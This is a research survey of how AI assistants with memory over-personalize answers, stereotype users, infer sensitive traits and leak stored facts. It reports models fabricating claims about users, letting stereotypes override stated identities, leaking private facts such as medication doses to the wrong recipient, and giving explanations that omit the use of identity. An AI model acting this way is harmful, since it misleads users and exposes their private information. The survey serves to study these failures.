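The near-perfect scores without memory mean little, because a model that knows nothing about the user has no personal details to bring up. Among the memory systems, plain search, which retrieves pieces of old conversation, caused the least over-personalization. MemU and MemOS, which build summaries or a picture of the user, caused the most. Yet MemOS was the best of the five at recalling facts, scoring 44.1 on a separate test where plain search scored 34.1, so a developer who considered only recall would choose one of the worst systems for over-personalization.

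The instructions again encouraged personalization, though less bluntly than in RPEval. The model was told to act as the user's friend and bring in memories "when relevant". GPT-4o-mini scored the irrelevance and sycophancy questions. Its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (about 0.68), so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

### Checking relevance before answering

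Feng and colleagues' remedy is RP-Reasoner, a method based on Bayes' rule. Before writing the answer, it ranks the three options for each memory (ignore, support, dominate) by likelihood and by prior, then picks the one with the best combined rank. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

With RP-Reasoner, GPT-4.1 left out an irrelevant preference in 70% of its answers, up from 6%. When a request came with several preferences, all of them irrelevant, the four models ignored all of them in 42% to 63% of answers, compared with 0% to 18% before. The method helped much less when relevant and irrelevant preferences were mixed, as they nearly always are in a real profile. When one to three relevant preferences appeared among irrelevant ones, the models handled all of them correctly in only 1% to 4% of answers.

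The researchers also tried RP-Reasoner on failures from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. It handled 83% of the individual memories correctly, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt, and handled all the memories correctly in 73% of the cases, compared with 48%.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped them choose labels, but when they wrote answers, they almost never ignored an irrelevant preference. The prompt probably explains much of this. It included instructions to analyse the user's preferences and finish with a personalized suggestion, so the reasoning began from the assumption that the preferences mattered.

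A simpler approach is to filter the memories before they reach the model that writes the answer. Hu and colleagues' filter, Self-ReCheck, judges separately whether each retrieved memory would help with the question. With Qwen3-8B, it raised OP-Bench scores by 29% on average. Recall also improved by 3%, perhaps because the model had fewer irrelevant memories to deal with.

The team tested five other ways of filtering, condensing or revising with GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the memory system, the best one recovered between a quarter and just over half of the score lost by adding memory. One filter that used worked examples of relevant and irrelevant memories removed everything about adoption from Caroline's budgeting question. With Mem0, it raised the score on unrelated questions from 48.2 to 88.7, but the score on bait reached only 70.0. Bait is harder to filter because it resembles requests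 where the memory would be useful.

The easiest remedy is to change how memories are arranged, leaving the memories and the model unchanged. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped memories by area of life instead of presenting them as one list. Across seven models, the best layout reduced the leakage of memories from one area into another by 8.8% on average, a small gain that takes almost no effort.

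### What people prefer when the memories are their own

RPEval and OP-Bench used invented requests, and outsiders decided whether a memory belonged in the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead collected judgements from 87 people about their own questions to ChatGPT. Each participant built an editable profile from past chats and recent events. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote two answers to each question, one with nine retrieved memories and one with none, and the participant chose between them.

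The researchers varied the instructions for using the memories. The conservative version allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version allowed it where relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive version encouraged the model to use personal context whenever possible.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
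|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Aggressive | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Under the ordinary instruction, people had no clear preference overall between answers with and without memory, but under the aggressive instruction they clearly preferred answers without it. Preferences also varied by model. With the ordinary instruction, people preferred answers with memory from GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%) and Claude (48% to 37%), but answers without memory from Gemini (60% to 31%).

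These figures come from atypical questions, because a language model selected 15 of each person's 100 recent questions, favoring those where memory changed the answer most. People's choices were also unstable. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

Automated judges chose answers with memory more often than the participants did. In the comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to train an assistant could easily make the assistant use memories more than people want.

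To avoid this, the researchers built a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a person will prefer and can supply the score used in training. They used a language model to generate possible reasons for people's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then merged these reasons into a short list of features, 12 in one run, and fitted a weight to each. The reward model adds up the weighted differences between two answers and converts the total into a probability. On 291 clear preferences, always tested on people left out of the training data, it was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory.

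The number of headings and the length of the answer had the most weight, followed by the relevance of the memories and whether they justified the answer's assumptions about the user. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when the model used only the features related to memory. The model has therefore learned something about appropriate memory use, but an assistant trained to score well with it might also learn to write longer answers with more headings. The researchers have not yet used the model to train an assistant.

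### Why users cannot correct every mistake

Over-personalization is sometimes a minor nuisance that users can fix with one sentence. Google advises users to correct Gemini in the chat, for example by telling it to remember that they don't eat meat. Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture also contained a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned the town before. This explanation is plausible, though models' explanations of their own output aren't always reliable. Willison told ChatGPT to "ditch the sign" and got the picture he wanted.

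He could correct that mistake because he could see it. In another test, he asked ChatGPT to work out where a photo had been taken, then realized that it could have learned the location from his earlier chats. He had to repeat the experiment, because a correct guess would have looked the same whether it came from the photo or the chats. A traveller can see the coffee shops in an Australian itinerary but not the places that Gemini left out to make room for them. The participants who judged answers to their own questions could compare them with answers produced without memory, which users normally can't do.

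Stale facts can be even harder to notice. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later event makes an earlier memory out of date without anyone saying so. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for a commuting plan. The best existing model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The paper's own prototype recognized the change 91% of the time when asked directly, but adapted its advice only 32% of the time.

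Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, report that the newer information was in the model's input in about two-thirds of the cases where the prototype failed to adapt. They also had language models check draft answers for outdated assumptions. The checkers found 44% to 100% of the outdated assumptions when the question or answer stated them, but only 6% to 38% in open-ended advice, where they usually went unstated. A user who has moved from Seattle to Austin would probably be better than a checker at spotting a Seattle park in a list of weekend ideas, but might not notice that a household budget still assumes Seattle rents.

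Sun and He address this by starting from what has changed in the user's life and comparing the draft with each change. This raised the score on Chao and colleagues' test from 68.6% to 73.6%. But finding unstated changes requires more inference about the user, which can introduce new errors. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who lived in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in their boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that they have moved away, although they might be on holiday.

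A user's correction may not last. Someone who objects to the running socks has fixed one answer, but the marathon is still on the calendar and the profile contains no false entry to delete. Gemini also sometimes loses corrections that should change the profile. Google gives the example of a user who says they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google says this often happens with more ambiguous prompts, which are the ones a profile is supposed to help with.

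## Stereotypes as a substitute for evidence about the person

An assistant that plans an Australian holiday around coffee shops at least starts from something the user likes, whereas stereotype-based inference starts only from a belief about a group the user seems to belong to.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking ChatGPT for five project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT used both readings, but how often it used each depended on the user's stored name. If a woman gets education projects and a man gets engineering ones, the assistant has used their names to decide what they meant, although a name is very weak evidence of what anyone studies. The difference between names disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of "5".

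### From a cue to a guess

The inference usually goes from a cue to a group, then from the group to a preference or purpose. The cue can be a name or a dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than they did speakers of standard American English, though the texts never mentioned race.

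Either step can fail. The assistant may infer that a user who designs clothes as a hobby is a woman when he is a man, or it may correctly infer that a user is a woman and then wrongly assume she isn't an engineer. Both steps also rely on associations learned from training text, which may not match real-world proportions.

An assistant can use someone's occupation or hobby without stereotyping them. If a nursery teacher asks for ECE projects, their job is good evidence that they mean early childhood education. But it is poor evidence of how they decorate their home, because the only link between the two is a belief about what teachers are like.

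The relevance checks that help with over-personalization won't catch these errors. Someone's gender may well be relevant when they ask what to wear to a wedding, so a relevance check would let an inferred gender through. The assistant would have to check where the information came from.

### What models add to three facts

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how much models make up about a user they barely know. They invented 150 users with 15 attributes each, but gave the models only three facts about each one. One user was a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing at the weekend, and had a cat that knocked over their coffee. From such facts, each model wrote a dating profile, a weekend itinerary and a letter of recommendation, chose a $100 birthday present, described the user's home and guessed what caused the user most stress.

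Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then picked out every claim about the user and sorted it into one of four classes:

- grounded, if it restated a fact, such as that the user enjoys rock climbing;
- reasonable, if it took one common-sense step, such as calling someone a possible night owl because they were watching anime at 4am;
- stereotyped, if it relied on a group, such as giving a software engineer a modern, functional apartment;
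- fabricated, if nothing supported it, such as saying that the climber wanted a partner who shared a passion for adventure.

Only the three facts counted as evidence, so a guess that matched the user's hidden attributes was still labeled stereotyped or fabricated. One human annotator sorted 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 90%.

In the table, "unsupported" combines stereotyped and fabricated claims. The last column shows the share of its own claims that each model put in either class when the researchers asked it to audit its answers. All figures are percentages.

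| Model | Grounded | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Unsupported, by the judge | Unsupported, by the model's own audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.4 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6 | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 25.5 | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 23.7 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
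| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.9 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.9 | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.9 | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.9 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9 | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

Every model made unsupported claims at least 35% of the time. Stereotypes account for only about a quarter of these claims on average, and the rest are fabricated. The better models fabricated less than the worst ones, but they didn't stereotype less.

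These rates are too high to apply to ordinary chats. The models were instructed to be specific and personalized, and two of the tasks were to say what the assistant thinks about the user, which invites guessing. The judge also counted claims that the task implied, for example that a user who wanted a weekend itinerary was planning a trip. The description of the home had the highest rate, with 57.8% of claims unsupported and 19.8% stereotyped. For the birthday present, which is closer to a normal request, 27.0% were unsupported and 8.8% stereotyped, even though the models could have based their answers on the user's stated hobbies.

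The models did much better when the researchers asked them to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of those items incorrect. The problem seems to arise when a task requires a fuller picture of the person than the evidence can provide.

A third of the invented users fitted common stereotypes, a third defied them and a third were neutral. One who defied them was a male kindergarten teacher who had just knitted a scarf and lifted 500 pounds. The models made fewer unsupported claims about users who defied stereotypes (37.0%) than about those who fitted them (44.8%), and about two-thirds of the difference came from fewer stereotyped claims. This mildly encouraging result suggests that evidence about a person can displace a stereotype. But these users had revealed what made them unusual, and a model would have no such evidence about a teacher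 who lifted weights but hadn't mentioned it. The rate for neutral users (43.9%) was almost as high as for stereotypical ones.

### Why a model's own audit is a poor guide

Having a model check its claims before it stores them may not reliably catch the unsupported ones. Across the 12 models, those that flagged fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims (rank correlation −0.60, 95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). Qwen3-8B flagged the fewest and made the most. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply a looser standard for what counts as reasonable. The correlation is very uncertain with only 12 models, but the individual cases are enough to show that a developer shouldn't choose a model because it flags few of its own claims.

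A model's audit is more useful for comparing that model's answers with one another. The researchers tested how well each audit identified the answers that the judge rated worse than that model's median, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine of the 12 models scored above 0.7, and the best reached 0.83, but Qwen3-8B scored only 0.58. An audit could therefore help a memory feature flag answers for a second look, if the developer has calibrated it for that model.

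Unsupported claims do more damage once a system stores them. In a small pilot with two invented users, the researchers had models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The model kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described a first trip to a big city for fun. The instructions told the models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which explains some of the growth, but they also meant that the model should have removed that entry.

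Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant that kept such a record, as Grundy did, could treat "probably lives in a city" as a guess to confirm.

### When the user has already said who they are

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether users can prevent such guesses by stating the relevant fact. They generated 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a user asked for advice over six rounds. Only some users gave their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start. The conversations then included foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral, such as bread, or that people associate with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

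The team applied linear probes to the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, to estimate what each had inferred about the user. They trained the probes only on introductions that stated the attribute outright or gave no information, so the probes couldn't learn to treat miso soup as a sign of race. TalkTuner's developers had used invented chats that were full of stereotypes.

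When the user had not given their race, the probe in Gemma classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time by the end of a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. In Llama the share rose from zero to 24.6%, and in OLMo it stayed at zero.

The models revealed almost none of this when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group less than 3% of the time in reply to "What is my race?" and similar questions. Indirect questions revealed more. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Across all the indirect questions about race, it mentioned Asian identity in 25.8% of answers after stereotypically Asian topics and about 2% after neutral ones.

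Gemma's probe gave the strongest signal of the three, yet only 0.2% of the model's indirect answers mentioned Asian identity. Its inferences about gender were more visible. Stereotypically female topics led it to treat the user as a woman in about 40% of indirect answers, up from about 20%.

In the hardest test, the user stated one identity and then raised topics associated with another. These are some of the results for Gemma at the end of the conversation:

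| User's stated identity | Topics associated with | Probe gave the stated identity | Probe gave the stereotyped one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Men | 69% | 29% |
| Man | Women | 56% | 41% |
| Non-binary | Women | 37% | 60% |
| Non-binary | Men | 27% | 56% |
| White | Asian people | 32% | 68% |
| Black | Hispanic people | 24% | 74% |
| Black | White people | 97% | 3% |
| Older adult | Children | 96% | 4% |

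In Gemma, stereotypes outweighed what users said about themselves for non-binary users, for white users whose topics suggested another race, and for most users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Gemma generally kept users' stated age and socioeconomic status. Llama kept most stated identities, including Black, Asian and Hispanic ones, but all three models were less reliable on gender. When women discussed stereotypically male topics, Llama's probe identified them as women in only 55% of cases.

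The errors affected some answers. Gemma's indirect answers treated non-binary users as men 23% of the time after they talked about stereotypically male topics, compared with 3% after neutral topics. An assistant could not reasonably ask these users to do more than they already had.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used TalkTuner's method to shift the activations towards the stated identity. This made the user's stated group the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. The answers also mentioned the stated identity more often, which isn't always an improvement. When the researchers shifted the activations too strongly, the answers became repetitions of the group's name.

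For users who had not stated an identity, the team pushed the models' activations towards "no information". That mostly failed, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The method can restore information the user gave, but it can't yet stop the models from guessing when a user hasn't stated an identity.

These conversations contained far more stereotypes than most real ones, because every round could add another about the same group. The models are also small and dated, and the associations came largely from the United States. The results show that a stereotype can override a stated identity, but not how often this happens in today's products.

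### What happens to the answers

Kantharuban and colleagues found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite two more of the paper's findings. The neighborhood and college recommendations were a poorer match for where Black users actually live and study than for where white users do, so the models weren't reproducing the real pattern accurately. When asked, the models also gave no indication that the user's identity had affected the answer.

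OpenAI's study of names, by Eloundou and colleagues, is much larger and closer to everyday use. The team took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers under different stored names. The comparisons covered millions of chats, six models and 66 common tasks. A language model judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as advising John to be a nurse and Mary to be a doctor.

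Over random English requests, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. Rates were higher in open-ended tasks. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% in story writing, while every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly between names. Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were one exception, because ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The model's ratings of racial stereotypes matched people's ratings less closely, so the racial results are less certain.

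The study also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward. When asked "What is 44:4", one early version of GPT-4o mini brought up a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa and chromosomes for a user named Anthony. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

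These results are reassuring, but they concern a weak cue. A first name reveals much less about a user than six rounds of conversation about their hobbies, and replaying only the first message excludes anything that builds up later. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, lists other limits, including its focus on English, common US names, two genders and four racial groups. The results may also depend heavily on the choice of cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different ways of signalling a group can lead to different conclusions, so a model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike could still treat two dialects differently.

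In 2026, OpenAI ran a newer version of the name test on GPT-5.6. The user gives a typically male or female name in a greeting, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because GPT-4o mini gave highly biased answers to them. It considers them about ten times harder than normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate everyday bias. This assumes the ratio is the same for every model. Prompts chosen for an old model's stereotypes may also miss those of newer models, and the test doesn't cover race or stored memories.

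The effects of stereotyped personalization over months of use are also unclear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalized models, instructed the models not to speculate about participants beyond the information provided. It therefore did not measure the effects of such inferences, which the researchers call an important gap.

### Who gets the wrong answers

An assistant that relies on an accurate belief about a group can still fail the same people repeatedly. Suppose 70% of a group of 1,000 people prefer option A and the rest prefer option B. They all make the same ambiguous request ten times, and their preferences don't change. An assistant that guesses A for everyone will be wrong for the same 300 people all ten times.

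Suppose another assistant uses evidence about each person and is also wrong 30% of the time, but its errors are random and independent. It fails as many people on each request, though they are different people each time.

| Method | Failures per request | People never failed in ten requests | People failed all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess A for everyone | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| Random errors at the same rate | 300 on average | about 28 | almost certainly 0 |
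| Choose A at random 70% of the time | 420 on average | about 20 | about 8 |

Measured by average accuracy, the first two methods would both score 70%. With random errors, a typical person gets three bad answers out of ten and may conclude that the product is unreliable. With the group guess, 700 people always get what they want and 300 never do.

The third method, randomizing the guess, is a poor solution. It raises the number of failures to 420 (30% of the 700 people who prefer A, plus 70% of the 300 who prefer B), and the people who prefer B still do much worse. It is far better for the assistant to remember corrections. If each of the 300 corrects it once, there are 300 failures on the first request and none on the next nine.

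Switching to another assistant may not help a person who doesn't fit a stereotype. The 12 models in *The Personalization Mirage* stereotyped at similar rates, and if they learned the same stereotypes from similar text, they would all guess wrong about that person.

### Whether people are owed more than a base rate

A base rate is the share of a group that has some trait, such as the 70% in the example. The case for using one is that it is evidence, and ignoring an accurate base rate produces more wrong answers overall. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that demographic personalization might maximize users' expected benefit in some settings, but they note that a name does not reliably reveal a person's demographics.

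An assistant that refuses to use group information still generalizes. When it knows nothing about a user, it chooses the most common reading among all users, which relies on a base rate for a larger group. If most people who ask for hair care advice have straight hair, the default answer will repeatedly fail people with tightly curled hair. A guess based on race might serve more of them, though it would fail those it misclassified.

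In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not treating their choices as if their group had already determined them. An assistant can still use statistics on this view, but it would be wrong to rely on a stereotype and suggest nursery projects to a user who has told it about her engineering degree.

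Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is more skeptical of the objection. In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), he points out that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalizations. A user's past searches help predict the next one only because people tend to be consistent. He concludes that statistical discrimination can be compatible with treating someone as an individual. On this view, the assistant's fault in many of the cases above was neglecting better evidence, and a group statistic would be acceptable if nothing better were reasonably available.

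Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief that someone tips badly, based on their race, can itself wrong that person, even if the evidence supports the belief and it is true. Critics reply that people can't choose their beliefs at will, and that the wrong must lie in how they act. A language model may have no beliefs in the relevant sense, so Basu's argument is hard to apply to one. But the critics' reply doesn't help the developer much, since a company does choose whether its product stores a guess about someone's race.

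The case for using base rates is weaker for an assistant than for an insurer. An insurer often can't find out how carefully each customer will drive, so it has to rely on groups, but an assistant is already talking to the person and can usually ask. The argument also requires an accurate base rate, and nothing in these studies suggests that the models had one for software engineers' apartments.

### When the user can see and correct the guess

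If the assistant says "These are projects for early childhood education", the user can ask for engineering instead. Giving the reason is more awkward here than in the Giants example, since many people would find "because you seem to be a woman" insulting. A developer still needs a record of the reason. Without it, the correction will fix the project list but leave the inferred gender in place. The models' own explanations can't provide that record if they leave out the use of identity, as Kantharuban and colleagues found.

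Making wrong guesses easy to correct reduces the harm but doesn't spread it evenly. Under the invented penalties from the Giants example, when a guess is 70% likely to be right, the average loss is 3 units if the assistant answers silently, 1.7 if it states its assumption and 2 if it asks. But when it states its assumption, the 700 people who prefer A lose only 0.5 each, while the 300 who prefer B lose 4.5. If the assistant asks, everyone loses 2. For a single request about project ideas, the lower average probably justifies the uneven losses. If the same people would have to correct the assistant every week, asking is fairer, and it soon leads to a lower total loss too if the assistant remembers the reply.

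An assistant should be more cautious about inferring protected traits such as race, gender and religion. A wrong guess can repeat an insult the person has heard many times, and even a correct guess may be unwelcome. The assistant usually doesn't need to know the trait. It can ask "Education or engineering?" or offer both men's and women's coats, so the user can answer without disclosing the trait.

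Sometimes the trait does matter to the answer. For example, the right health checks depend on a person's age and anatomy, so an assistant that ignored them would give worse advice. That is a reason to use what the user has stated, or to ask. An assistant that guessed from a first name could fail to remind a transgender man about cervical screening.

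## Privacy when an assistant infers what it was not told

An inference about a user's health can be correct and still intrude. Suppose a woman spends a few weeks asking an assistant for low-sugar recipes and the carbohydrate content of meals. The assistant concludes that she has diabetes, which she never said, and saves the conclusion to memory. Months later, a colleague who is booking hotels for a work conference asks what she needs, and she has the assistant draft a reply. The draft requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. She skims it and sends it, and the colleague can now guess that she has diabetes.

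The assistant drew an inference, stored it and then used it, and each step can intrude on the user's privacy on its own. The inference might help her if she asks whether a dessert is "okay for me", but she may not want software to draw conclusions about her health, and this one could be wrong because she may have been cooking for her father. Storing it keeps it available long after the recipe chats have ended, including to anyone else who opens her account. Using it in the email disclosed it to the colleague, and deleting the memory can't undo that once the colleague has read the email.

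An assistant can also use a memory without mentioning it, for instance by leaving dessert cafés off a list of places for a team outing. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether such influence leaves traces. The researchers gave models 15 memories about a user and a routine writing task, then had a program guess from the finished text whether a particular memory had been in the input. The program could do better than chance even when the text never discussed the memory. The researchers argue that a memory irrelevant to the task crosses a boundary if it shapes the text, even if a reader can't recover it.

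### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory of why sharing the same fact can be harmless in one setting and violate privacy in another. Under the theory, a flow of information has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and conditions of transfer, and it respects privacy when all five fit the norms of the setting. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects confidentiality, so the doctor violates the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer.

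The table applies the theory to the diabetes case and to a second case. In the second, the user once asked how to support a brother with depression, and the assistant later mentions the brother's illness in a draft invitation to a family party.

| | Recipe chat | Hotel email | Party invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The assistant, on her behalf | The assistant, on her behalf |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | A colleague | Relatives |
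| Subject | The user | The user | Her brother |
| Type of information | What she wants to cook | Signs of a health condition | Mental health |
| Conditions of transfer | For help with recipes | For booking a room | She mentioned it to get advice, and he agreed to nothing |

The brother is in the weakest position. His sister may be entitled to seek advice about him, but he can't see or delete what the assistant stored, and her privacy settings don't reflect his wishes.

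Inference is hard to fit into the theory because the woman never told anyone she had diabetes. If the type of information depends only on what she typed, no health information flowed until the assistant wrote the email. A broader reading also counts what a recipient can work out, which makes the recipe chat itself a flow of health information. This reading fits the case better, but it would turn many ordinary chats into medical disclosures. The theory also depends on established norms, which exist for doctors but hardly yet for a product that helps the same person with recipes, taxes and work email.

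### Which inferences users accept

Asking users is one way to find out what the norms might be, and Monteiro and colleagues did so in a May 2026 study of 18 regular ChatGPT users. The participants were between 18 and 54, half were women, and 15 used a chatbot daily. Each uploaded their exported ChatGPT history to a tool that generated inferences about them, such as "may feel work pressure while sick", and linked each one to the messages behind it. Participants then rated about 12 inferences each. They picked half of these themselves, and the tool picked the other half from those it scored as most sensitive.

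They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising:

| Participants' view of the inference | Number | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Least intrusive and least surprising | 82 | 4.8 |
| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.2 |
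| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.7 |

One woman was startled by the suggestion that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her earlier chats.

Participants objected to some inferences because they were wrong. The tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in as a fact about that participant, and it treated another's single request as a habit. Participants also objected to accurate inferences, and considered 23 of the 166 accurate ones not worth the system knowing. One participant said that someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for work may see no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt violated by an inference about legal records that touched on gender identity.

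Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and why. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. Participants were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests.

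Beyond an off switch, they wanted to see the messages behind an inference, correct or withdraw it if it was wrong, keep it but restrict who could use it, and let it expire when it concerned a temporary situation. Several wanted to approve each transfer to an outside party. Monteiro and colleagues recognize that constant requests for approval could become a burden.

The study's participants knew AI well and all lived in the United States, and the tool may not have inferred the same things as ChatGPT, so the ratings are a poor estimate of how the public would react to ChatGPT's actual profiles. The finding that surprise matters probably applies more widely. It counts against the assistant in the diabetes case, because someone asking for recipes has little reason to expect a diagnosis.

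### How much models can infer from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that such inferences need very little explicit information. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It inferred that one writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a maneuver drivers make there.

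The answers counted as correct came from human readers, who could also search the web and see which forums the comments came from, so the score measures agreement with those readers, not with the users. The researchers had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. Even so, ordinary anonymization gave little protection. After a commercial tool removed names, places, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still identified the user's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

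Later systems have automated more of the work. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used four cooperating AI agents to collect a person's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. With GPT-4, the system found an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, some of them health conditions. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and Carlini (2026) identified people by matching pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles.

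Chat histories reveal personal traits too, some more accurately than others. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared how well traits could be inferred from the ChatGPT logs of 212 people in India and from their search and viewing histories. Its score penalizes both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were better for gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). An assistant connected to a user's search and video history, as Gemini can be, could use the source that works best for each trait.

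In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 80% of GPT-5.2's inferences about users' interests received high scores, compared with 67% for where they lived and 45% for who was in their family. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were most protective of information about their relationships, which may also be the subject an assistant infers least reliably.

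### Memories that reach the wrong recipient

The hotel email is an example of a memory leaking from one setting into another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests for such leaks with ten invented users, each with about 147 stored facts and about 46 messages to write to recipients such as a landlord or a doctor. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each message while playing three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

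The models sometimes disclosed facts to the wrong recipient. One letter to a financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medicine, and a message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. Across five drafts of every message, GPT-5 revealed 25% of the facts at least once where it shouldn't have, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. These are worst-case figures, because a fact counts as leaked if even one draft wrongly reveals it. They don't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something.

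Leaks also accumulate with use. With one draft counted per message, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. Stricter privacy instructions reduced leaks but also led the model to omit more necessary facts. Sorting memories by topic would solve only part of the problem. In the messages to the financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones.

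Hannoon and colleagues chose not to use this test for their own work on memory layouts, partly because much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The test also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much better at not naming a sensitive fact, but Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *InferPriv* that they still reveal it indirectly.

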